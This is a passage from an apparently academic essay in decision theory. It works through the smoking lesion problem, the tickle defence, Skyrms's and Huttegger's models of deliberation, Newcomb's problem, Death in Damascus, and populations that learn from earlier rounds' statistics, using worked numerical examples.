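- P(craving | feels one, abstains) = r / (r + 9)

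The lesion has a probability of 0.5 given a craving and 0.059 without one, a difference of 0.441. The probability of the lesion is therefore 0.059 plus 0.441 times the probability of a craving.

| Accuracy q | P(lesion) if she smokes | P(lesion) if she abstains | Cancer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.268 |
| 0.7 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.282 |
| 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.231 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.056 |
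| 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.007 |

At an accuracy of 0.5, her sense of craving gives her no information, and the gap is the same as in the population. At 0.7 the gap is wider, because the feeling leaves her about evenly divided on whether she has a craving, and her act is most informative when she is that uncertain. The feeling narrows the gap only above about 0.82. At 0.9, abstaining would exactly cancel the evidence of the feeling and return the probability of the lesion to its base rate of 0.2.

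Even at 0.99 she abstains, because abstaining has an expected value of −44.3 and smoking −44.9. Among 10,000 people with her level of accuracy, 3,168 have a craving and feel it, and 68 feel one that they don't have. About 317 of the first group abstain, as do 61 of the second. About one in six of those who feel a craving and abstain is therefore mistaken about having it, so abstaining would be a sign that she is mistaken too.

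She returns to smoking when the cancer gap falls to 0.05. The two probabilities of craving differ by 80r / ((9r + 1)(r + 9)), so the condition is

0.8 × 0.441 × 80r / ((9r + 1)(r + 9)) = 0.05

The relevant solution is r ≈ 53.6, which makes q about 0.991, so she can be wrong at most about once in 115 times. A person who feels no craving needs an accuracy of only 0.962, because cravers are a minority and so fewer of the people who report no craving are mistaken.

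The figure of 0.05 on the right is the pleasure of smoking divided by the harm of cancer, 5 / 100. With cancer still at −100, the accuracy she needs changes with the pleasure:

| Pleasure of smoking | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 |
| 5 | 0.991 |
| 10 | 0.979 |
| 20 | 0.932 |

When the pleasure of smoking is small, she smokes only if her error rate in reading her own desires is below about 0.15 times the ratio of pleasure to harm. If she dreads cancer twice as much, this limit falls by about half. If smoking gives her more than about 28 units of pleasure, she smokes however poor her introspection is.

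The threshold also rises as cravings affect behaviour more strongly. If 70 per cent of people with a craving smoked and 30 per cent of people without one did, an accuracy of 0.957 would be enough. If those figures were 99 and 1 per cent, she would need 0.9992.

### If cravers never abstained

Now suppose that everyone with a craving smokes. A smoker who knows she has the craving can look up the cancer rate for people who have it and smoke, which is 50 per cent. But to calculate V(abstain), she needs the rate for people who have the craving and abstain, and there are no such people. The observed frequencies don't settle whether half of them would get cancer, as with the smokers, or only 14.7 per cent, as with the abstainers the researchers observed.

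Only knowledge of the mechanism can settle whether abstaining would lower her risk. If she knows that the lesion produces the craving and the cancer by separate routes, and that cigarettes affect neither, she can infer that abstaining would leave her risk at 50 per cent. EDT allows this inference because her causal knowledge is part of her evidence. But needing that knowledge weakens the claim that EDT can manage without causal notions. In the original example, she could draw the same inference from the 32 cravers who abstained.

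She also has to be certain that she craves. If she has any doubt, abstaining would prove that she was wrong about the craving, because real cravers never abstain. At an accuracy of 0.99 the cancer gap is 0.35, and it doesn't shrink as her accuracy approaches 1, so she abstains at any accuracy below 1.

This case is closer to Eells's own premises than the original example. If a rational agent's beliefs and desires determine what she does, then all rational agents with the same beliefs and desires act alike. Given T, one of the two acts therefore has probability zero, so the probability of the lesion conditional on that act is undefined under the usual definition, which leaves one side of Khan's second equation undefined.

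Skyrms finds something similar in Newcomb's problem. An agent who knows in advance that she will maximize U also knows that she will do something ratifiable, and only taking both boxes is ratifiable. She therefore gives one-boxing a probability of zero from the start, which leaves its V undefined. EDT and CDT can't disagree about her case, but only because EDT has no V for one-boxing to compare with the V of taking both boxes.

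### Lewis's objection and Huttegger's reply

Lewis accepted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But in a passage Huttegger quotes, he replied that "decision theory should not be limited to apply only to the fully rational agent". A partly rational agent may be unable to tell how strong her beliefs and desires are, or something other than beliefs and desires may influence what she does. She can still ask which choice would be rational, and EDT may give her the wrong answer.

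The smoker whose sense of craving is right 98 per cent of the time is such an agent. She knows her own desires better than most people could claim to, yet under EDT she should still give up a harmless pleasure. As Sobel notes, Eells himself wrote that a decision theory should ideally be "applicable to less sophisticated agents".

Paul Horwich raised a related doubt, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. An agent might know her beliefs and desires perfectly and know that her choice comes from them, but not know how they produce it. If she isn't sure that she chooses by maximizing expected utility, her choice may still be evidence about its causes.

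Huttegger replies to Lewis that philosophers should compare the best versions of the two theories. Whether a theory gives good guidance is a separate question from whether a particular person can follow it. CDT also demands a lot of people, since a causal agent has to identify and weigh all the relevant causal relationships, which she may be unable to do. A theory can guide an agent only if she has access to the beliefs and desires it uses. Huttegger adds, following Robert Stalnaker, that this access needn't be conscious and that she needn't be able to put her beliefs into words.

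This is a fair reply if the question is whether the two theories disagree in principle. It helps the smoker less, because evidential theory requires her to know much more. The causal smoker could give almost 19 per cent probability to cigarettes being harmful and still make the right choice. Once she is sure they are harmless, she doesn't need to know anything about her cravings or her chance of having the lesion. The evidential smoker has to be sure that cigarettes are harmless and also know her own craving with an error rate below 1 per cent.

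In a further argument, Huttegger says that an agent acts with integrity when her choice depends only on her beliefs, her desires and a decision rule she endorses. The threshold of 0.991 assumes that the smoker is as likely as anyone else to give in to an urge, even though the urge adds nothing to the value she puts on smoking. If she expects that of herself, she does not expect to act with integrity. If she were sure that she would act only on her calculation of expected utility, smoking would be no sign of a craving, and she could smoke without knowing whether she had one.

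So she can go back to smoking if she either knows her craving almost perfectly or is confident enough that it doesn't influence her choice. Huttegger grants that an agent can rationally believe that hidden factors influence her, and that EDT and CDT can then still disagree. But he thinks hidden influences are a problem for the causal agent too. If she suspects them, she still smokes, but she can't believe that her reasons alone made her do it. In his words, she "may choose correctly for the wrong reasons", which is much the same complaint Sobel made about EDT.

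## How the correlation changes during one deliberation

An agent who doesn't fully know her own desires may learn more about them by thinking about what to do. Suppose the smoker starts out undecided, then notices that she is leaning towards a cigarette. People with the lesion lean that way more often than people without it, so she should now think it more likely that she has the lesion. If this changes how smoking and abstaining compare, it may also change which way she leans.

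Eells and Jeffrey expected that by the end of this process, her act would give her no further evidence about the lesion. In 1982 Skyrms built a model of the process and found that it can stop before that point. Harper (1993) reports in *Dynamic Deliberation* that Skyrms's later work on deliberation, much of it about games, grew out of this objection.

### The feedback loop

Let x be the probability the smoker currently gives to ending up smoking. This forecast is evidence about the lesion. With the population's figures, it puts her probability of cancer at

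P(cancer) = 0.433x + 0.165(1 − x)

That comes to 26 per cent if she thinks she is as likely to smoke as anyone else (x = 0.356), 19 per cent if she is fairly sure she will abstain (x = 0.1), and 41 per cent if she is fairly sure she will smoke (x = 0.9). A new probability of cancer can change the expected utilities of the acts. She knows she will choose by comparing expected utilities, so such a change gives her a reason to revise x, which would change the probability of cancer again.

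If she follows CDT, the loop doesn't change what she does. U is 5 units higher for smoking at every value of x, so x rises to 1 and she smokes. Her estimate of her own risk rises with x, to 43.3 per cent.

If she follows EDT, she calculates V from the probability of cancer given each act, and these probabilities need not change when x does. If they stay at 0.433 and 0.165, abstaining is 21.8 units better throughout, so her probability of smoking falls to 0 and her estimate of her risk of cancer falls to 16.5 per cent. Huttegger notes that writers on deliberation often hold these conditional probabilities fixed, and that in Newcomb's problem this leads almost every evidential agent to take one box.

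The tickle defence doesn't fit a model in which conditional probabilities stay fixed during deliberation. On Eells's account, the smoker learns about her beliefs and desires as she deliberates, and the more she knows about them, the less evidence her act can add about whether she will get cancer. The difference between her probability of cancer if she smokes and if she doesn't should therefore shrink as she deliberates. Her choice depends on when it shrinks and by how much.

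### Skyrms's model of Newcomb's problem

Huttegger sets out two assumptions that Skyrms made, for the case of an evidential agent facing Newcomb's problem. Let x now be the agent's probability of taking both boxes.

1. x rises while V is higher for taking both boxes, falls while V is higher for taking one, and stays put while the two are equal.
2. The correlation between her act and the million shrinks smoothly to nothing as x approaches either 0 or 1.

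Under the first assumption, the current V of each act is the agent's best estimate of its V when she finishes thinking. The second is meant to reflect the idea that an agent who is nearly certain what she will do has learned nearly everything about the attitudes that will make her do it.

The million gap is the probability of the million given one box minus its probability given both boxes. One-boxing has the higher V when $1,000,000 times this gap exceeds $1,000, that is, when the gap is above 0.001. By the second assumption, the gap is zero at x = 0 and x = 1, and with a good predictor it is far above 0.001 when she is undecided. Because the gap changes continuously with x, it must equal 0.001 at some low value of x, called p, and again at some high value, q, where the acts also tie.

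Deliberation can come to rest at 0 and 1 as well as at p and q. An agent who is certain of her act stays certain, at least under the common rules that change each probability in proportion to its present size.

To see which of these are stable, suppose she is slightly away from each one:

- Just above 0, the million gap is under 0.001, so taking both boxes has the higher V and x rises. Certainty of one-boxing is unstable.
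- Just above p, one-boxing has the higher V and x falls back. Just below p, x rises back. So p is stable.
- Just below q, x falls away towards p. Just above q, it rises towards 1. So q is unstable.
- Just below 1, taking both boxes has the higher V and x returns to 1. Certainty of taking both is stable.

So if she starts above q, she ends up sure that she will take both boxes, as Eells and Jeffrey wanted. If she starts anywhere else short of complete certainty, she ends up at p, where, in Skyrms's words, she is "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts" about one-boxing. Those doubts can be very small. Suppose, for illustration, that the million gap is 3.6x(1 − x), which makes it 0.9 when she is evenly undecided, as with a predictor who is right 95 per cent of the time. Then p is about 0.00028, and she ends up there unless she starts out more than 99.97 per cent sure of taking both boxes.

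Near-certainty about the act is not enough to support Skyrms's second assumption. If she is almost sure that she will take one box, learning that she has done so will hardly change her probability of the million, but learning that she has taken both might change it a great deal. Likewise, suppose a smoker is nearly certain that she will abstain. If nothing but a craving could make her smoke, the cancer gap would stay wide as x approached 0, and abstaining would be stable. The assumption also requires her to believe that whatever might still make her smoke has nothing to do with the lesion.

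### The smoker who stalls

Suppose she does believe this. Let x again be her probability of smoking, and let the cancer gap be

g = 1.072x(1 − x)

The constant makes g equal to 0.268 when she is evenly undecided. Smoking has the higher V when g is below 0.05, so the acts tie when x(1 − x) = 0.05 / 1.072 = 0.0466, which gives x = 0.049 or x = 0.951.

| Probability of smoking | Cancer gap | Higher V | Direction of x |
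|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.049 | Below 0.05 | Smoke | Up |
| 0.049 to 0.951 | Above 0.05 | Abstain | Down |
| 0.951 to 1 | Below 0.05 | Smoke | Up |

If her initial probability of smoking is 0.5, or the population's 0.356, it falls to 0.049 and stays there. She decides to smoke only if she starts out more than 95.1 per cent sure that she will. The probability at which she settles depends on how much she enjoys cigarettes. It is about 0.009 if smoking is worth 1 unit and 0.25 if it is worth 20. Above 26.8 units, the gap is never wide enough to deter her, and she smokes whatever her initial probability.

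An agent who stalls has not yet decided and has only a forecast of what she will do. Harper suggests reading this forecast as her best estimate of how she would choose if she had to choose on the spot. On that reading, the smoker would abstain about 95 times in 100. But the two acts have the same V at this point, so EDT gives her no reason to prefer abstaining, and Huttegger concludes that both acts are arguably permissible for such an agent. CDT permits only smoking. The theories still disagree, but by less than when the gap was fixed and EDT ruled out smoking.

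The model does not determine where she should begin. Harper raises this problem for games, showing that a player who starts by giving all her options equal probability can end up with what he considers the wrong solution. He thinks the approach needs some account of which starting points are reasonable. The smoker's case needs one too, because an agent who starts at 0.94 will almost certainly abstain and an agent who starts at 0.96 will smoke, though they have the same preferences and read the same studies.

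The model also shows one way she could alternate. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, observes that an agent who revises her forecast continuously settles down, at least in the two-act problem he discusses, while one who revises it in separate steps may swing back and forth. If the smoker starts at 0.06 and adds half of x(1 − x)(5 − 100g) to x at each step, she overshoots the tie, finds smoking better, overshoots again, and soon moves between about 0.034 and 0.058 indefinitely. Smaller steps would let her settle at 0.049. Only her inclination alternates, and within a narrow range, so she would very probably abstain whenever someone interrupted her.

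### Eells's answer: the urgency of acting

Eells replied to Skyrms in 1984. He kept the assumption that the correlation fades as the agent becomes certain of her act, but dropped the rule that her probabilities simply follow V. In his model, she also has an attitude toward how urgently she must decide. Late in deliberation, an agent who wants to decide avoids states of indecision, so she doesn't stay in the undecided state she reaches in Skyrms's model. Eells argued that she goes on to take both boxes.

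Huttegger objects that this changes the theory Eells set out to defend. Whether somebody rushes or procrastinates isn't reflected in how she ranks the outcomes. If it influences her choice through the way she deliberates, she is following a new theory that includes parts of EDT, and agreement between that theory and CDT would not reconcile CDT with EDT. Adding a penalty for delay to her utilities wouldn't help much either, because it would give her a reason to stop deliberating but, at the tie, no reason to stop on one side rather than the other.

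Huttegger also doubts that urgency favours taking both boxes at all, and the smoker's case illustrates a possible reason. At x = 0.049 she is much closer to certainty of abstaining than to certainty of smoking, so if hurry pushed her to the nearer certainty, she would abstain. For the argument to work, hurry must either move her past 0.951, through a long range where abstaining has the higher V, or leave her at 0 only long enough to notice that the gap has closed and change her mind. The second route is more plausible, but on it she changes her mind because of the shrinking gap, and urgency contributes little.

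### Huttegger's model

Eells dropped Skyrms's first assumption, and Huttegger drops the second. He thinks it wrongly equates finishing deliberation with becoming certain of an act. An agent might have learned everything she can about her own attitudes and still be undecided. She might also be nearly certain of her act but still have much to learn about why she will do it.

In his model the agent therefore keeps track of three quantities: her probability of taking both boxes, and her probabilities of the million given each act. The first follows V, as in Skyrms's model. The other two move towards each other regardless of how the first changes. When the million is more likely given one box, the probability given one box falls and the probability given both boxes rises. Once they meet, they stay equal.

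Suppose the million gap starts above 0.001. One-boxing then has the higher V, so her probability of taking both boxes falls at first. But the gap keeps shrinking, and once it drops below 0.001, taking both boxes has the higher V and her probability of doing so begins to rise. Because the gap never widens, that probability does not fall again.

In Skyrms's model she would have stopped at the tie. Huttegger asks why a rational agent should stop thinking just because two acts have the same V, when the remaining correlation shows that she may still have something to learn. He adds that even if she did stop there, the slightest further narrowing of the gap would break the tie in favour of taking both boxes.

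He first works this out for a simple case, in which the probability of the million given one box and its probability given both always add up to 1. She then ends up taking both boxes from every starting point, except some where she is already certain of something. The simplifying assumption alone is why she also ends up giving the million a probability of one half, which seems odd for someone who is sure to take both boxes and trusts the predictor. When the two probabilities vary separately, she still ends up taking both boxes, but her final opinion about the million depends on further details. In one version, she becomes certain that the opaque box is empty.

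The smoker's case takes only two equations. Write x′ and g′ for the rates at which her probability of smoking and the cancer gap change:

- x′ = x(1 − x)(5 − 100g)
- g′ = −kg

The bracket in the first equation is V(smoke) − V(abstain), and k is the rate at which the correlation decays as she thinks about herself. The gap starts at 0.268 and shrinks to 0.268e^(−kt) by time t. It reaches 0.05 when kt = ln 5.36, so the turn comes at t = 1.68/k. With k = 5 and starting at even odds, her deliberation runs as follows.

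| Time | Cancer gap | Probability of smoking | Higher V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.268 | 0.50 | Abstain |
| 0.1 | 0.163 | 0.17 | Abstain |
| 0.34 | 0.050 | 0.06 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 0.022 | 0.08 | Smoke |
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.42 | Smoke |
| 1.5 | Below 0.001 | 0.90 | Smoke |
| 2 | Below 0.001 | 0.99 | Smoke |

The speed k affects how far she goes in the wrong direction. With k = 20, her probability of smoking never drops below 0.34. With k = 1, it drops to about 1.5 in a million before it recovers. But she smokes in the end at every speed above zero if she has enough time.

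Time pressure therefore works against smoking in this model. If she has to act before 1.68/k, she abstains, because abstaining still has the higher V. If she has to act soon after that time, she smokes, although a moment earlier she forecast that she probably wouldn't. The wait is about four times as long in Newcomb's problem with the predictor who is right 95 per cent of the time. There, the difference between the probability of the million given one-boxing and given two-boxing has to fall from 0.9 to 0.001, which takes 6.8/k.

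She can't know this curve in advance. If she could foresee that she would end up giving cancer the same probability whichever act she considered, she would have no reason to rely on 0.268 in the meantime, and she could smoke at once. So the equations can describe only an agent who has to do the thinking to find out where it leads. Skyrms, in a passage quoted by Harper, says that the new information in deliberation comes from computation rather than perception, and that how to model this kind of learning is "a delicate question".

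### Correlations that deliberation cannot remove

Huttegger assumes that the correlation shrinks as the agent thinks. Skyrms had already shown that it can't always shrink to nothing. In his example, a "nice demon" predicts which of two acts an agent will choose. If the prediction is right, she gets 1 for the first act or 2 for the second, and if it is wrong, she gets nothing. She is certain that the demon has predicted correctly, and she starts out 90 per cent confident that it predicted the first act.

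V is 1 for the first act and 2 for the second, and these values can't change while she deliberates. To change them, she would have to give some probability to the demon's being wrong, which she ruled out at the start. If she did, a bookmaker could first get from her, for nothing, a bet that pays $1 if the demon is wrong, then sell it back to her once she thought it was worth something. If she ends up certain that she will do the first act, she is also certain that the demon predicted it, so U is 1 for the first act and 0 for the second, while V still favours the second. Skyrms concludes that no way of deliberating that is smooth and safe from such bets can make V and U converge from every starting point.

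He allows that a defender of EDT might reply that an agent shouldn't start with such extreme opinions. The smoker in the running example has none. She rules out no combination of act and lesion, because some smokers in the population lack the lesion and some abstainers have it. In the forum contributor's case, however, everyone who ever smoked had the lesion and nobody who abstained did. If she is certain that this holds for her too, the cancer gap is 0.8 and she can't reason it away without exposing herself to a sure loss, so she abstains however long she deliberates.

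If she lacks that certainty, her choice depends on how far the gap falls. If it levels off below 0.05, she still reverses course and goes back to smoking. If it levels off above 0.05, she never reverses course, and her probability of smoking falls to 0. For example, a smoker who feels a craving, and whose sense of it is right 99 times in 100, is left with a gap of 0.056, so she never reverses course.

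### Integrity, and what happens without it

Huttegger allows that the correlation may not always fade far enough. Deliberation can cycle without producing information, and some of the evidence may be unavailable to the agent, for instance if a predictor knows more than she does about how she decides. He expects the correlation to disappear when she acts with integrity. She knows her beliefs, desires and decision rule, and if she believes that nothing else influences her choice, then by the end of deliberation her act gives her no further evidence.

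The argument depends mostly on the condition that the two conditional probabilities converge. Huttegger builds this condition into the model, and the equations then show that the agent will take both boxes. They also show that a correlation that fades on its own schedule gets her past the point of indecision, whatever the details of the schedule, which wasn't obvious after Skyrms's objection. But the equations give no reason to expect the correlation to fade. That reason has to come from what the agent believes about how she chooses. Eells and Sober likewise say that their defence of EDT rests on assumptions about rational deliberation, not causation.

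Huttegger describes the agent as "of two minds" when integrity fails. One part of her weighs the reasons, and she can inspect it directly. The other part influences what she finally does, but she can study it only from outside, as an investigator would. Her position differs from Ramsey's, in which her present act is never evidence about the past, and from that of the alarmed friend, who has only the population's statistics to go on. EDT's recommendation depends on how much of her choice she attributes to the second part.

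Suppose the smoker's deliberation removes every source of correlation except her doubt about whether the lesion influences her choice as it does other people's. She then goes back to smoking only if she is over 81 per cent sure that her reasons alone will settle what she does, the same threshold as before she deliberated. Deliberation helps her only if it raises that confidence, for example if she finds that she can explain her inclinations and that they follow the arithmetic.

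But thinking could also make her too confident, if the lesion worked partly by making people trust their own reasoning. The model treats what she learns about herself as true, so it describes what follows once she has become confident but can't show that her confidence is justified.

### Death in Damascus

The smoker's case and Newcomb's problem are easier because in each, one act is better whatever the hidden state is. Khan applies Huttegger's model to a problem without this feature, taken from an old story that Gibbard and Harper brought into decision theory. A man meets Death in Damascus, learns that Death will come for him the next day, and flees to Aleppo, where Death had already planned to find him. In Khan's version, Tereza knows that Death has reliably predicted where she will be. If she is in the same city as Death tomorrow, she dies. Surviving is worth 10 units, and making the journey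 subtracts 1.

| | Tereza stays | Tereza flees |
|---|---|---|
| Death comes to Damascus | 0 | 9 |
| Death comes to Aleppo | 10 | −1 |

A causal agent finds no settled answer here. As Armendt explains, the more she leans towards Aleppo, the more confident she becomes that Death will be there, which makes Damascus look better, and the same happens in reverse. Under plausible assumptions her deliberation ends at a tie. In Khan's version the acts tie when she gives Death's being in Aleppo a probability of 0.45. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time about either city, that happens when her probability of fleeing is about 0.449. (Khan gives 0.474, which doesn't follow from these payoffs, but her argument doesn't depend on the exact figure.)

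An evidential agent who takes the correlation at face value stays, because Death will probably find her wherever she goes and staying saves the fare. With the same predictor, V is 0.1 for staying and −0.9 for fleeing.

Suppose Tereza deliberates as in Huttegger's model. Khan assumes that the probabilities that Death is in Aleppo, given that Tereza stays and given that she flees, move towards each other by equal amounts. Khan thinks this is reasonable because both start from the same predictor and neither deserves more weight. They begin at 0.01 and 0.99 and meet at 0.5. V is then 5 for staying and 4 for fleeing, so Tereza becomes certain that she will stay. The correlation is gone, but she still disagrees with the causal agent, who remains undecided.

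The reason lies in what each comparison depends on. Write s and f for the probability of Death's being in Aleppo given that Tereza stays and given that she flees. Then

V(stay) − V(flee) = 10(s + f) − 9

Staying is better whenever s and f add up to more than 0.9. When they approach each other by equal amounts, their sum doesn't change, so V is exactly 1 unit higher for staying throughout her deliberation, and she ends with the choice she would have made at the start. If the sum had started below 0.9, she would have fled.

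Khan shows that one-boxing in Newcomb's problem has the higher V only while the probability of the million given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than 1,000 / 1,000,000, the small sure gain divided by the large prize. For the smoker, the corresponding threshold is 5 / 100, or 0.05. Any process that makes the two conditional probabilities converge must eventually bring their difference below the threshold.

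Tereza might reach the causal agent's state of indecision if the two probabilities moved by unequal amounts. But Khan points out that they would have to meet at exactly 0.45, just when her probability of fleeing happened to have the right value. If they met anywhere else, she would go on to one of the two certainties. Khan calls such an agreement forced.

Tereza's final state is also strange in another way. She is certain that she will stay in Damascus and thinks Death is an excellent predictor, but she gives even odds that he is waiting in Aleppo. The causal agent would treat her growing certainty as a reason to expect Death in Damascus. The evidential agent can't, because once s and f are equal, changes in her forecast no longer affect where she thinks Death will be. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* makes a similar complaint about the cinema-goer, who removes the correlation by becoming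 convinced that there is popcorn. In both cases the agent's choice depends on her opinion of the hidden state once the correlation has gone, and removing the correlation doesn't guarantee that this opinion is sensible.

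## A population that learns from earlier rounds

The population's cancer statistics stayed fixed while the smoker deliberated. But if everyone follows EDT, people's choices in one round become part of the statistics that others read in the next. This leads to a puzzle that often comes up in online discussions of the smoking lesion. If everybody in a country follows EDT and knows the figures, nobody smokes. There are then no smokers with a high cancer rate, so it is unclear what keeps people from smoking.

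### When nobody smokes

If nobody smokes, P(cancer | smoke) is zero divided by zero, and V(smoke) has no value to compare with V(abstain).

But people who have decided to abstain sometimes slip. If even one person in a million does, P(cancer | smoke) is defined again, though it now describes only people who slipped, so its value depends on who they are.

Economists rely on slips for the same reason. Spiegler (2023), in *Behavioral Causal Inference*, models people who choose between two acts by looking at how each act turned out for earlier people like them. He allows for a small probability that people take the act they think is worse, which he calls a tremble, and works out what they do as that probability shrinks towards zero. The people in his model want to know what an act causes, and they mistake a correlation for a causal effect. They aren't trying to follow EDT, but they compare the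 same conditional frequencies as an evidential agent who takes the statistics at face value, so his results apply to her too.

The three illustrative cases below build on the running example. Each round has new people, who all follow EDT and look only at the frequencies from the previous round. In the first round, people smoke out of craving, which produces the same cancer rates as earlier, 43.3 per cent for smokers and 16.5 per cent for abstainers. As before, people who value smoking at 5 abstain when the cancer gap is above 0.05.

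### Accidental slips

Suppose 1 per cent of people in each round do the opposite of what they decided, whether or not they have the lesion. After the first round, everyone decides to abstain, and 1 per cent smoke by accident. A fifth of these smokers have the lesion, and so do a fifth of the abstainers. In both groups 26 per cent get cancer, so the gap is zero.

The people in the next round read these figures and calculate a V of −21 for smoking and −26 for abstaining, so they smoke. From then on, people abstain only by mistake, and a fifth of them have the lesion, the same as among smokers. The gap in lesion rates stays at zero, and everyone else keeps smoking. They have reached the causal agent's conclusion, after one round in which people went without cigarettes for no benefit.

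Accidental slips break the link between the lesion and smoking, just as paying a random half of the population to smoke would. Spiegler uses trembles of this kind to show that when everyone has the same tastes, there is always an equilibrium in which nobody makes a mistake. (An equilibrium here is a pattern of behaviour that people have no reason to change once they see the statistics it produces.)

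The population has to be large for this to work smoothly. Among 10,000 people, only about 100 slip in each round, and their cancer rate varies by chance. About one time in eight, the measured gap will exceed 0.05 when the true gap is zero, and the people in the next round will abstain. With 100,000 people, this almost never happens.

### Slips that the lesion makes more likely

Now suppose that after everyone has decided to abstain, carriers slip into smoking 3 per cent of the time and non-carriers 1 per cent. Carriers who smoke are then 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.006 of the population, and non-carriers who smoke are 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008. This gives

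- P(lesion | smoke) = 0.006 / 0.014 = 0.43
- P(lesion | abstain) = 0.194 / 0.986 = 0.20

The cancer rates are 44.3 per cent for smokers and 25.7 per cent for abstainers, a gap of 18.6 percentage points. V is −39.3 for smoking and −25.7 for abstaining, so everyone abstains again. The same slips produce the same gap in the next round, and nobody ever decides to smoke.

Making slips rarer would not remove the correlation between smoking and the lesion. If carriers slipped three times in a million and others once in a million, 43 per cent of the few smokers would still have the lesion. The correlation depends on the ratio between the two slip rates. If non-carriers slip 1 per cent of the time, a carrier rate above about 1.42 per cent is enough to keep everyone abstaining.

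This is more realistic than purely accidental slips, because people who crave cigarettes are surely more likely to slip than people who don't. Carriers have cravings four times as often as non-carriers, so abstention sustains itself if a person with a craving is about 1.8 times as likely to slip as a person without one. The rates of 3 and 1 per cent would require people with a craving to slip 3.7 per cent of the time and others 0.3 per cent. In that case a person who knew whether she had a craving, and could look up the figures for people like her, would find no gap, but the general figures don't separate people with a craving from people without one.

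The population's history also matters. Suppose the same people had started as smokers, and 1 per cent of them abstained by accident whether or not they had the lesion. They would find no gap and would go on smoking. Two countries with the same lesion, preferences and decision theory could therefore settle into opposite habits. This would not happen if the lesion made people less likely to abstain by accident. If carriers abstained by accident a third as often as others, the few abstainers would be unusually healthy, the gap would be about 0.10, and the smokers would quit in the next round.

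### When carriers enjoy smoking more

In the cases so far, everyone enjoys smoking equally. Suppose instead that the lesion works through taste, so that smoking is worth 5 units to carriers and -5 to everyone else. Both groups slip 1 per cent of the time. People know whether they enjoy cigarettes, but they can't use their own taste as evidence about the lesion because nobody has recorded the tastes of earlier smokers and abstainers. Spiegler makes the same assumption.

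In a round where people simply follow their tastes, carriers smoke and non-carriers abstain, apart from slips. Among smokers, 96 per cent have the lesion. Cancer develops in 87 per cent of smokers and 10 per cent of abstainers, a gap of 0.77, so in the next round everybody chooses to abstain. The only smokers are then people who slipped, and because carriers and non-carriers slip equally often, the gap vanishes. People who enjoy smoking now have no reason to abstain, so they smoke again and the gap reappears. The population alternates between these two states forever.

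Each round's statistics give the people who read them a wrong estimate of the gap in their own round. Those who give up cigarettes expect a gap of 0.77, but their behaviour produces a gap of zero. Those who return to cigarettes make the opposite mistake. People who understood this pattern could predict the error and would use the gap they expected in their own round instead, so the alternation would break down.

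Gradual change also ends it. Suppose a few more of the people who enjoy smoking take it up whenever the gap is below 0.05, and a few give it up whenever the gap is above 0.05. If the steps are small enough, the population settles where the gap is exactly 0.05, much as the deliberating smoker stalled at a tie. At that point about 1.4 per cent of carriers smoke. Out of 100,000 people, about 284 carriers and 800 non-carriers smoke, and their cancer rate is 31 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for abstainers. Most of these 284 carriers also smoke by accident. Only about four carriers in 1,000 decide to smoke, but non-carriers smoke so rarely that these few are enough to maintain the gap.

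Carriers are worse off when the population settles down than when it alternates. While it alternates, they miss a harmless pleasure in every second round, but once it settles, nearly all of them miss it in every round.

Spiegler has a similar example about students deciding whether to take a degree with a lot of mathematics. Those who like mathematics are also good at it, and they later earn more whatever they study. The others see that mathematics graduates earn more and credit the degree. For illustration, suppose a fifth of students like mathematics, high earnings are worth 1 unit, and choosing against one's taste lowers a student's payoff by 0.5. In equilibrium, 20 students in 100 take the degree because they like mathematics, and another 20 take it for the money. Half of the graduates then earn well and nobody else does, so the degree seems to add 0.5, exactly offsetting the reluctant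 students' loss. If more of them took it, a smaller share of graduates would earn well, and the degree would no longer seem worth taking against one's taste.

The mistake therefore limits itself, because the correlation weakens as more people act on it. Spiegler shows that the average loss in this example can't exceed the share of students who like mathematics times the share who don't, or 0.16 here. But if the penalty for choosing against one's taste were below 0.2, all the reluctant students would take the degree. This could last only if the rare students who didn't take it mostly disliked mathematics, so that the degree still seemed to raise earnings. The smokers are in a similar position, because a cigarette is worth so little compared with avoiding cancer that a small difference in who smokes is enough to deter nearly everyone.

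### Using one's own taste as evidence

The alternation stops permanently once people can compare themselves with others who share their tastes. Everyone who enjoys smoking has the lesion, and because of slips, some of them smoke and some abstain in every round. Ninety per cent of them get cancer whether they smoke or abstain. V is −85 for smoking and −90 for abstaining, so they smoke. For people who dislike smoking, V is −15 for smoking and −10 for abstaining, so they abstain. Smoking and cancer are still strongly correlated in the whole population, but the correlation no longer affects anyone's choice.

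This is the tickle defence again, applied to public records. The smoker needs to know both her own taste and what happened to other people who share it.

It can matter whether people all take account of the same facts. In another of Spiegler's examples, a company makes a profit only when its finances and technology are both good, and its executive's actions have no effect on this. Suppose each is good half the time, independently of the other. Half of all executives see a report on finances, the other half see a report on technology, and each adopts a costly strategy when the report is good. An executive who knows that her finances are good looks up other companies with good finances. Two-thirds of those that adopted the strategy made a profit. None of the others did, because their executives had all seen bad reports on technology. She therefore adopts the strategy if it costs less than two-thirds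 of the profit, and her choice helps to mislead the executives who see the other report.

In this example the correlation lasts even without slips or differences in taste. Spiegler proves that, without either, it could not last if people could be ranked so that those at each level took account of everything considered by those below, and more. The best informed would see that the act makes no difference and stop varying their behaviour. This would remove what was misleading the next best informed, and so on down the ranking. The result doesn't apply to the smokers whose lesion causes slips, because the lesion influences people who can't observe it.

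### One round or all of them

So far people have looked only at the previous round. Real statistics often combine many years, which changes how quickly people respond. Suppose all rounds are the same size and everyone looks at the pooled figures.

With accidental slips, the smokers of the opening round now remain in the data. Each later round in which everyone abstains adds only a few smokers, so the old cases are slow to lose their influence. After n such rounds,

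P(lesion | smoke) = (0.148 + 0.002n) / (0.356 + 0.01n)

This starts at 0.416 and falls slowly towards 0.2. The pooled gap drops below 0.05 only after 90 rounds of abstaining, and then everyone smokes. People who looked only at the latest round would have found this out after one round of abstaining.

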